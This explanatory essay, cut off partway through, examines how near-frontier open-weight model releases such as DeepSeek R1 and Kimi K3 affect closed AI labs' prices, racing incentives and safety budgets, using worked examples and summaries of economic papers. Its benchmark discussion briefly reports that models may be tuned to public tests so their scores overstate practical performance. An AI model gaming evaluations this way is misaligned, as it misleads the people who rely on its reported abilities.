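# How open-weight AI releases near the frontier affect closed labs' incentives and safety spending

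## What a near-frontier open-weight release is, and how it could reach a safety budget

A large language model takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next small piece. Its weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that store what the model has learned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and usually adapt it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service or a partner's. Closed labs are companies that make their money mainly by selling such access. The main examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

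"Open" means less for AI models than it does for software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A user gets the finished model without the means to rebuild it.

The frontier is the level of the most capable models available to the public at a given date, and closed models have usually set it. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the first open model to approach it was Meta's Llama 2, in mid-2023. Since then, several open-weight models have scored close to the best closed ones at release. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, have drawn most of the attention. Both raise the question of whether a closed lab facing a much cheaper rival will earn less and then spend less on making its models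 safe.

### How open weights cap a price

Labs measure and sell model use in tokens, chunks of text a few characters long. Business customers pay one price per million input tokens, the text they send, and a higher price per million output tokens, the text the model writes. Other customers pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant or a coding tool. This revenue first covers the direct cost of serving customers, which is mostly for accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models. The share of revenue left over is the gross margin. The lab has to fund research, training the next model and safety work from the gross margin or from investors' money.

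Nobody else can sell a closed lab's model without the lab's consent, so its price can be well above the cost of serving it. Publishing a model's weights removes that protection. Suppose a server rents for $40 an hour and generates 20 million tokens in that hour (both figures are invented). Serving then costs $2 per million tokens. If a host charges $10, a competitor can rent the same server, load the same file and charge $6, and further competition can push the price down towards $2. Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* that the cost of renting accelerators bounded R1's price, whatever DeepSeek charged.

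The cap limits a closed lab's prices only indirectly, because the lab sells a different model. If customers see the open model as a fair substitute, the lab can exceed the cap only by as much as they value its model's extra ability and whatever else comes with it, such as tools, reliable capacity, support and contractual guarantees.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed nearly any use. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at each step, which keeps it cheap to run. On mathematics and science tests, it scored about the same as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

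DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Even GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model without extended reasoning, cost $2.50 and $10.

The reported cost of training was just as striking but much less certain. DeepSeek put the cost of training the base model at $5.576 million. A later account put the computing cost of the reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model learned to reason by trial and reward, at about $294,000. Taboga compares these figures with Stanford's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The comparison favors DeepSeek because its figure for the base model leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. DeepSeek also supplied most of the numbers itself, and outside analysts soon disputed them.

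The price cap does not depend on who was right about that, because once the weights are out, a host needs to recover only the cost of serving the model, not the cost of training it. The claim about training costs mattered to investors because, if good models were that cheap to make, the world might need fewer chips.

### Kimi K3, and the difference between a token and a task

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and compares their prices, gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in reasoning, coding and knowledge work. K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges the same ranking and "a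 noticeable gap in user experience".

K3 was no bargain in the manner of R1. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where its previous model had cost $4 for output. That is half of Sol's output price and less than a third of Fable 5's, but the price of a token is a poor guide to what a customer ends up paying. The bill for a job is the number of input tokens times their price plus the number of output tokens times theirs, and models differ widely in how much they write to reach an answer. K3 wrote about 132 million output tokens to get through the Intelligence Index, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million that comes to $1,980, four-fifths of the whole bill. Taboga compares the cost of running the full set of tests:

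| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

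Opus 4.8 has a lower output price than Sol but costs more to run through the tests. Although K3's output tokens are 50% cheaper than Sol's, running the tests on K3 is only 29% cheaper. The gap is smaller still in Artificial Analysis' own averages per task from the day after the release, which were $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the six models, at less than half the speed of Sol or Fable 5. On either set of figures, K3 was a near-frontier model at close to a frontier price. Two slightly weaker models, one of them closed, completed the same tests for under a third of the money.

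The cap on K3's price is also looser, because its licence is stricter than R1's. Under a clause quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a business that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 and $15. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, Moonshot was seeking a 30% share of the American clouds' income from the model. A host that pays such a share on top of its hardware costs has little room to undercut Moonshot.

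A company that runs K3 only for its own use falls outside that clause. But the file is 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators working together, so this is practical mainly for large users. The argument that open weights drive a price down to the cost of hardware therefore fits R1 well but K3 only in part. K3 costs more than the median large open-weight model, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives as $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output, almost exactly what DeepSeek charged for R1.

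### How far behind open-weight models are

A closed lab's lead time is the number of months between the release of its model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Lead time matters commercially because it lets the lab charge for capabilities that nobody is giving away yet.

The newest measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until the next strong open release. By the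 same method, K3 was 95 days behind at its release and R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview.

Other measurements give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average gap of four months for early 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, whereas Raschka places K3 closer to the frontier than R1 was.

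The disagreement between public and private tests is probably the most important of these, since developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to tests that everyone can see. Amazon (2026) suggests how large the effect may be. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of training data, they scored 58.6 and 85.3 respectively. Amazon is not a neutral tester, as it has a competing open-weight model and a stake in Anthropic, but its results agree with the benchmark study. They also agree with *On Kimi K3*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed at a gap of about six months for K3 and thought its scores were better than its practical performance.

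Three months is therefore the low end of the range, and the lead may be two or three times as long for demanding private work. All these figures compare only public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Most of the leading open-weight developers of late 2026 are Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* places Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai (the maker of GLM) and InclusionAI behind Moonshot and within five points of one another. Xiaomi is not far behind them. Amazon leads the American group with Ergo, released on 1 December and 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. Thinking Machines and Meta also publish weights, as does Mistral in France. Several of these developers are at about the same level, so the pressure on a closed lab's sales does not depend on one company's plans.

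### From a release to a safety budget

Everything so far concerns markets. For a release to touch safety, a chain of events has to hold from end to end.

A near-frontier open-weight release could affect a closed lab's safety work in three steps, none of them certain. First, the lab cuts its prices or loses customers. This may not happen. Taboga argues that most customers buy a whole service, of which the weights are one part. Second, the lab's gross margin falls, or investors who expect it to fall put in less money. But cheaper tokens may bring in so much extra use that total profit rises, or the cost of serving may drop as fast as the price. Third, the lab, now short of money, spends less on safety or releases its next model sooner, with less testing. This step is the least certain, because managers could cut something else, published safety rules or the law could hold the spending in place,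 and banks and hospitals that pay for assurance might even reward a lab for spending more.

Competition can also lead directly to earlier releases. A lab with plenty of money may still hurry a model out because an open-weight rival has just caught up with its current one, and the lab's accounts would show no sign of financial strain.

Open releases could also have the opposite effect, by weakening the incentive to race. If open-weight developers soon match whatever a closed lab builds, being first is worth less. For a lab that earns an extra $100 million (again an invented figure) for each month in which its model has no open equal, a twelve-month lead is worth $1.2 billion and a three-month lead $300 million. A lab that expects the shorter lead has less reason to spend heavily on being first, and perhaps less reason to skimp on safety.

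The same calculation can also give a lab reason to hurry. If the open rival will arrive on a fixed date, a month of extra testing costs the lab $100 million in both cases, which is a twelfth of the larger prize but a third of the smaller one. If the rival can catch up only by studying the closed model after its release, the delay postpones the lead without shortening it. The investor Tunguz (2026) considers whether rapid copying will slow innovation and concludes that competition "tends to do the opposite". His evidence, a handful of recent technical advances and cost cuts, shows that labs are moving fast but not that they would have moved more slowly without open rivals.

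Safety spending, the last link in both chains, is the money, staff, computing power and calendar time that a lab gives to making and testing its models for safety. These can change independently. A lab could hire more safety researchers and, in the same year, halve the weeks between the end of training and release. Accelerators running safety tests cannot serve customers or train the next model at the same time, so a chip shortage could limit safety work even in a lab with money to spare. A lab whose revenue triples can also double its safety budget and still spend a smaller share of its revenue on safety. Outsiders can follow token prices and share prices daily, but they have to infer safety spending from release dates, published rules and what labs choose to disclose.

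## Economic models of profit and the incentive to race

A free model just behind a closed lab's best model reduces what the lab earns, but that doesn't by itself determine whether the lab builds its next model faster or slower. The lab's earnings depend on how far it is ahead of the free model, while the reward for building a better model depends on how much more it would earn than the one the lab already sells.

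### An illustrative example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed lab sells to a million identical customers, who can also run a free open-weight model. Both models cost the same to run, so the example leaves that cost out. Each customer values the lab's current model at $80 a month and would value its next one at $100. If the free model is worth $40 a month to them, the lab can charge at most the $40 difference for its current model, because at any higher price they do better with the free one. The lab earns $40 million a month, and its next model would earn $60 million.

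Now another developer publishes an open-weight model worth $70. The lab's current model earns only $10 million a month, and its next model would earn $30 million. The lab's income has fallen by three-quarters, but the next model would still add $20 million a month, as before.

| Value of the free model | Current model earns, per month | Next model earns, per month | Gain from the next model over 12 months |
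|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40m | $60m | $240m |
| $70 | $10m | $30m | $240m |
| $90 | nothing | $10m | $120m |
| $70, if customers ignore any advantage under $15 | nothing | $30m | $360m |

The last column shows the most the lab would spend on a model that it expects to sell for a year. When the free model is worth $90, it is worth more than the lab's current one, and half of the next model's improvement only matches what customers already get for free, so the lab has a reason to slow down. In the bottom row, customers find a paid contract a nuisance and will not sign one for an advantage worth less than $15. The lab's $10 advantage then earns nothing, and a new model wins back all of the lab's business, so the lab has a reason to speed up.

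The lab may also have to leave the market. Suppose the next model costs $200 million to build and everything else costs $240 million a year. With the free model at $40, the lab builds the next model and makes $280 million. With the free model at $70, it loses $80 million if it builds and $120 million if it does not. Building is still the better choice, but the lab survives only if investors cover the loss or managers cut other costs, including safety staff. An open release could reduce a safety budget without weakening the incentive to build the next model.

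### How far the simple result holds

The top three rows follow an argument that people who study AI risk have debated online. Suppose a customer would pay f(x) per day for a model that cost x to train. A lab whose model cost y, facing an open-weight model that cost x, earns nm(f(y) − f(x)) from n customers over m days. Moving up to a model that cost z adds nm(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on x. If a better open-weight model, costing x′, will arrive after k days and land between y and z, the upgrade is worth nk(f(z) − f(y)) + n(m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)), which falls as x′ rises. In the example, the amount a customer would pay for the quality of the free model rises from $70 to $90 after six months, which reduces the upgrade's value from $240 million to $180 million. Better open-weight models therefore either weaken the incentive to race or leave it unchanged, much as free copies can weaken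 the incentive to invent when there are no patents.

The argument assumes that there is only one closed lab, that its customers are identical, that it cares only about profit, and that its training costs do not change when others publish their work. Critics have challenged all four assumptions.

The result depends most on the assumption that customers are identical. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) lets them differ in how much they care about quality. A customer with sensitivity s gets a net benefit of sq − p from a model of quality q at price p, and picks the model that gives the larger benefit. Suppose there are a million customers, with s spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a closed lab sells quality 10 for $5 a month (these figures are again invented). Without a rival, the lab serves the half of customers with s above 0.5. If a rival offers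 quality 6 for $2, only customers with s above (5 − 2)/(10 − 6) = 0.75 stay with the lab. Raising quality from 10 to 11 at the same price would then bring in 150,000 customers, compared with about 45,000 without the rival.

That strong incentive to hurry depends on the lab keeping its price at $5. If the lab instead sets its most profitable price in each case, the improvement is worth about $220,000 a month with the rival still at $2 and $250,000 without the rival. In this model, a cheap rival makes a closed lab hurry mainly when the lab is slow or unwilling to cut its price.

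Labs also have motives besides profit. A lab might prefer not to push the frontier, and hold back for as long as its current models earn enough to keep it in business. A near-frontier open release makes holding back unaffordable, so the lab pushes ahead. Defenders of the simple model reply that such reluctance only scales down the reward from every advance, so the comparison doesn't change. This is true of a mild preference, but not of a lab choosing between a new model and bankruptcy. Critics add that founders of AI companies are unusually sure of their own success, so poor profit prospects may take a long time to slow them. Prestige matters too. A developer that wants to have the best open-weight model will hurry when somebody else releases a better one, even if it earns nothing from doing so, and this shortens the closed labs' lead.

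The economic model fits governments least well. A state that considered itself too far behind to compete may start spending heavily once an open-weight model brings its researchers close to the state of the art. It may also believe that the first country to gain a large enough lead wins outright, rather than earning a reward proportional to its lead. Open weights could then reduce the commercial incentive to race while increasing the strategic one.

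### Escaping competition

Several closed labs operate close to the frontier, so each competes with the others as well as with the free model. The standard account of innovation among close rivals comes from a 2005 paper by the economist Philippe Aghion and co-authors. In its model, two firms are either level or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 100, a laggard earns nothing, and level firms earn 40 each if competition between them is soft or 10 each if it is fierce. A level firm that innovates escapes this competition and becomes the leader, so it gains 60 if competition is soft and 90 if it is fierce. A laggard that innovates only draws level, so it gains 40 if competition is soft and 10 if it is fierce. Tougher competition therefore gives closely matched firms more reason to innovate and laggards less. In the paper's data on British firms, patenting rose with competition up to a point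 and then fell.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which held the top two places when Kimi K3 came out, look like the closely matched firms. But the effect of a free rival on them depends on whose profit it reduces. Start from soft competition, where taking the lead is worth 60:

- The free model reduces level labs' profit from 40 to 20 but a leader's only from 100 to 90. Taking the lead is now worth 70, and the labs push harder.
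- It reduces both profits by 30. The prize is still 60, as in the worked example.
- It catches up with each advance so fast that a leader earns only 50, and level labs earn 20. The prize drops to 30, and the labs ease off.

So the escape effect applies to closed labs only if a new lead lasts long enough to pay.

A lab may also upgrade to defend its existing business. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) splits the gain from a new model into two parts, SA + (S − S₀)W, where A is the value of the new work the model makes possible, W is the value of the existing market, and S and S₀ are the lab's market shares with and without the upgrade. Suppose a leading lab has 70% of a market worth $100 million a month, and a new model would add $10 million. If its follower does not improve, upgrading raises the lab's share to 85% and gains it $23.5 million. If the follower does improve, the leader has more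 reason to invest, because upgrading keeps its share at 70% when it would otherwise fall to 50%, a gain of $27 million.

The result reverses if the new model would open up $100 million of new work. Upgrading then gains the leader $100 million if the follower does not improve and $90 million if it does. Followers therefore spur a leader most when its existing business is large compared with what the next model adds. This is probably the position of an established closed lab making frequent, modest upgrades. However, the calculation ignores any fall in prices, and a free follower that reduces the value of the whole market leaves the leader less revenue to protect.

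### Why followers give their models away, and how a leader can respond

Developers behind the frontier keep publishing strong models, although in Aghion's account fierce competition should discourage laggards. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) offers an explanation. In its AI race, companies or countries each choose whether to open their models. Opening a model brings outside help, such as bug fixes, extensions and recruits, but also lets rivals learn from it. Each player wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible deficit, so it opens its model if the help it receives exceeds what its best rival gains.

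In a hypothetical race, three labs have progress scores of 100, 95 and 70. If the third lab opens its model, it gains 4 points and each of the others gains 2, so its gap to the leader shrinks from 30 to 28. If the leader opened its model, it might also gain 4, but the second lab could gain 6 because the leader's model is more advanced, and the lead would shrink from 5 to 3. The leader therefore keeps its model closed, while the third lab opens its own. In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from developers behind the closed frontier, which broadly fits this pattern.

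Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated the payoff from openness with data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In their model, developers choose how open to be, and companies that build applications choose which model to adopt. The immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. Jamison and Yu infer that developers accept this loss for the sake of later benefits, as outsiders adapt the model, the developer learns from their work, and its next model attracts more users. The estimate is preliminary and rests on a calibrated cost of openness. If it is roughly right, free rivals will not disappear just because giving models away loses money today. They may still become less open as they catch up, since work by Habibi, which Jamison and Yu cite, found that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model nears the frontier.

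*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer that knows a cheaper rival is coming. The other players are a company that builds an application on the developer's model and the rival itself, which enters in the second of two periods. The developer chooses a high or a low fee and how open to be, meaning how much information and tooling it publishes. Openness makes both its own model and the entrant's easier to adapt. The application company gets better at working with the developer's model the more it uses it, but loses that advantage if it switches. It stays if the advantage is at least as large as the entrant's gain from openness.

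The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is. The results below apply the paper's formulas to three strengths of learning, using the values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations.

| Strength of learning | Strategy | Fee in first period | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Application company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | switches to the entrant |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | stays |
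| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | stays |

If the customer learns little from using the model, the developer charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer leave. When learning is stronger, the developer keeps the customer, first by publishing less and then by cutting the fee so that the customer uses the model more and learns more.

A law requiring full openness can backfire when the developer would otherwise charge the low fee. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it charges the high fee instead. At a learning strength of 0.25, the customer's first-period investment in adapting the model falls from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call it an openness trap when this early loss exceeds the later benefit of an entrant's model being easier to adapt. Jamison and Yu summarise the 2025 version of the paper more broadly, as finding that spillovers to rivals may reduce investment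 and welfare. In the November 2026 version, an openness requirement reduces welfare only in some of the cases where the developer would otherwise charge the low fee, and raises it or leaves it unchanged in all others.

A closed lab can respond to a cheap follower without racing, by cutting prices or making its customers' experience harder to transfer. But Xu and colleagues hold the AI models' underlying capability fixed, and Mladenovic and colleagues treat each player's own research progress as given, so neither economic model can show whether open releases make closed labs develop faster.

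### Distillation and the length of the lead

How long a new lead lasts depends on how rivals catch up. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs commonly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

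Anthropic used network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies to attribute the campaigns to the three developers. It competes with all three and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The accusation also does not show how much the copying helped.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a large gap in computing spending several-fold but does not close it, and calls the evidence patchy. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, combined. The size of the model being trained matters more than the amount of data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A copy of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition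 against the original's 79.8%, while a copy with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks distillation is becoming less important because imitation contributes less to the final result as developers do more reinforcement learning. Also, the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

Copying may also work less well on long tasks. If a model has probability ε of making a fatal error at each step, its chance of failing within T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. Suppose the original errs on 0.2% of steps and the copy on 1%. Over ten steps, the original fails 2% of the time and the copy 9.6%, a difference that a customer might tolerate for a lower price. Over 100 steps, the figures are 18% and 63%. Short tests can therefore understate how far the copy lags on long tasks. A copy trained by imitation can do even worse, because one mistake puts it in a situation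 that its training examples never covered, where further mistakes are more likely.

One way around this is to retry. If the copy detects each error and gets a second attempt, its failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.01%, and over 100 steps it fails only 1% of the time. *The Task Frontier Race* concludes that cheap followers should do best where mistakes are visible and reversible, as in much of coding, and that frontier models should keep their premium where mistakes are hidden or permanent. Another way is to teach the copy better. In *From Correction to Mastery* (2025), the student model attempts the task itself and the teacher model corrects its first serious error. A student with 7 billion parameters matched a teacher with 72 billion. Anthropic says DeepSeek was already using Claude to grade answers as well as to supply them. Taboga treats the effectiveness and cost of distillation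 as unresolved, which seems right.

A closed lab can influence how much others copy its models. In the model by Sen and colleagues, a rival buys its training examples at the lab's own price. As that price rises from a low level, the rival copies more, but beyond a threshold it copies less, because it can win customers with a weaker, cheaper model. A lab that cuts a high price to compete with a cheaper rival may therefore lead that rival to copy more. If the lab can detect copying reliably, a large enough penalty stops it, though customers then face a monopoly. If the lab can't, it can distil its own model and sell the cheaper version, which leads to more releases but doesn't advance the frontier. Epoch AI mentions that a lab could also keep its strongest models in-house or offer them only to selected customers.

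Distillation also affects how much a closed lab gains by releasing early. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A closed lab gains little by releasing early against a rival that has to wait for the lab's model in order to copy it. If Lambert is right that distillation matters less than it did, more rivals will release models without waiting for closed labs to release theirs, and closed labs will have more to lose by waiting.

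## Economic models of safety investment under competition

A lab can lose income or decide to hurry without cutting its safety work, so several economic models treat safety as a separate choice that a lab weighs against speed, performance or profit. These theoretical models identify conditions under which an open release would reduce safety spending, but they do not measure what any lab spends.

### Racing at the expense of safety

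*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weaker skills by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

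Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The follower can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can raise s until these payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 80%.

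Extra teams usually raise the danger, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer together. Knowledge can raise it too. For μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

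A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and can see a rival close behind, but no particular reason if it knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own. Adding teams generally raises the risk. It can lower the risk, however, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be very capable and can be careful and still win. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

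An open-weight release probably increases the number of teams, since a group that could not have trained a near-frontier model can start from the published one. It also tells teams more about each other, but mainly about the model's size, design and running cost, because anyone can already test a closed model by paying for access. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust, so enmity between teams might fall.

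The effect on the leader's advantage is less obvious, because only the gap to the runner-up matters. A release from a third-place lab, such as Kimi K3, would not make the leader less careful if it helped the first two labs equally, as in the example based on the work of Mladenovic and colleagues. The leader would become less careful if the runner-up learned more from the published model than the leader did, or if the open-weight developer moved into second place.

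All of this assumes a single prize that one team wins once. A lab that comes second in today's market still has customers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

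The effect of a firm's budget on the risk also reverses at that critical number of firms. With fewer firms, larger budgets reduce the risk, so an open release that cut closed labs' income would increase it. With more firms, the same loss of income would slow the race and reduce the risk. It is unclear which case describes the present market. An open release may also add firms, which increases the risk in either case.

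### A provider, its customers and the cost of accidents

Most AI failures are nothing like a catastrophe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies ordinary ones, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. One provider sells access to its model to several firms that compete with one another. They act in this order:

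1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

The AI model makes production cheaper but causes accidents, which cost the firms money through fines and lost reputation. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's task, and β reflects how quickly accidents fall as data increases. The accident cost that more data can reduce is b, and a is the rest of the cost.

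In a hypothetical example of the bargaining, ten firms use the model, ρ is 0.5 and β is 1. Accidents cost each firm 100/(k + √n) in total, and a unit of safety data costs 1, whoever pays for it. Each firm wants a combined safety level, k + √n, of 10, because at that level one more unit would save as much as it costs. The firm adds whatever the provider does not supply.

Every unit of √n that the provider supplies therefore saves each firm 1, or 10 in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of that saving, it earns 5√n from data that costs n, so it maximizes its profit at n = 6.25. The combined gain to the provider and the firms would be largest at n = 25. The provider underinvests because it pays for all its safety training but receives only half the benefit.

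In this example, the final products are just as safe as they would be with the larger investment. Each firm adds 7.5 units instead of 5 to reach the same level of 10, at a higher total cost. Underinvestment makes the products less safe when the industry would do best to leave all the safety training to the provider, which may be the case when the provider serves very many firms.

Competition among the firms generally has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can reduce safety investment, because it lowers the firms' profits.

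### When the customer can use an open-weight model instead

In an appendix, Tsoy adds an open-weight model that the firms could use if bargaining with the provider fails. In the example, suppose the provider's model is worth 37.5 to each firm before subtracting costs of 10 for accidents and 7.5 for safety training, which leaves a gain of 20. Without an open model, the firm's only alternative is to do without AI, so the firm and the provider split the whole 20.

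Now an open-weight model appears that is just as capable but lacks the provider's extra safety training. A firm using it would have to add 9 units of safety itself to reach the same level of 10. Its accidents and safety training would cost a total of 19, compared with 17.5 on the provider's model. The provider's model is therefore worth only 1.5 more than the free one, and the firm and the provider split that amount instead.

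| | No open-weight model | Open-weight model available |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per firm, above the cost of serving it | 10 | 0.75 |
| Provider's profit after safety spending | 94.75 | 2.25 |
| Provider's safety data (n) | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Safety level of each firm's product | 10 | 10 |

The provider loses 98% of its profit but spends exactly as much on safety as before, because another unit of safety training still saves the firms the same amount and the provider still gets half of the saving. Tsoy finds the same pattern when several providers compete, as long as it is hard for firms to switch between them. If switching were easy, the providers would undercut one another until they earned nothing from serving customers and left the market.

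The result does not depend much on the assumption that the open model behaves like the provider's. If the open model were less capable, the provider could charge more, but it would still gain the same amount from another unit of safety training. The exception is when a rival can copy the provider's safety work into the open model by distillation. Better safety training would then improve the free alternative too, so the provider would earn less from that training.

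A more serious gap is that the example includes the provider's costs for serving customers and safety training, but not for developing the model. If the provider also had to spend 20 on development, it would make a profit of 74.75 without the open rival and a loss of 17.75 with it. If that loss drove it out of the market, the firms would use the open model and pay for all their safety training themselves. Tsoy notes that safety would then generally be lower, because no provider would be doing work that benefits every firm.

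The result that falling fees don't weaken the provider's incentive to invest in safety also assumes that its customers stay. In the example, the provider's safety investment rises with the square of the number of firms it serves. If half of them left for the open model, it would cut its safety data by three-quarters, from 6.25 to about 1.6.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk, which much of the safety work at frontier labs aims to prevent. A travel agency will pay for fewer embarrassing answers because those answers hurt its own business. It has no such reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, since most of that harm would fall on other people. The lab gets no higher fee for this work, so it has to fund the tests from its general income, which an open rival reduces. The finding that safety investment stays the same is therefore most convincing for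 safety that customers want anyway, and is weak evidence about the rest.

### Newcomers and weak rules

In Tsoy's model, safety training costs money but does not make the AI less useful. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes that safety and usefulness conflict, and that the public and regulators hold an established company to a stricter standard than a newcomer. Each company labels some of its training data with the most useful answers and the rest with the safest ones, and its AI learns a compromise between them. More data brings the AI closer to this compromise but does not change the compromise.

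Suppose the established company has to label 20% of its data for safety. However much data it has, its performance error cannot fall below 4% (0.2 squared) of the squared distance between the most useful answers and the safest ones. A newcomer that labels all its data for usefulness needs only a finite amount to get below that error and overtake the established company, even if the established company has unlimited data.

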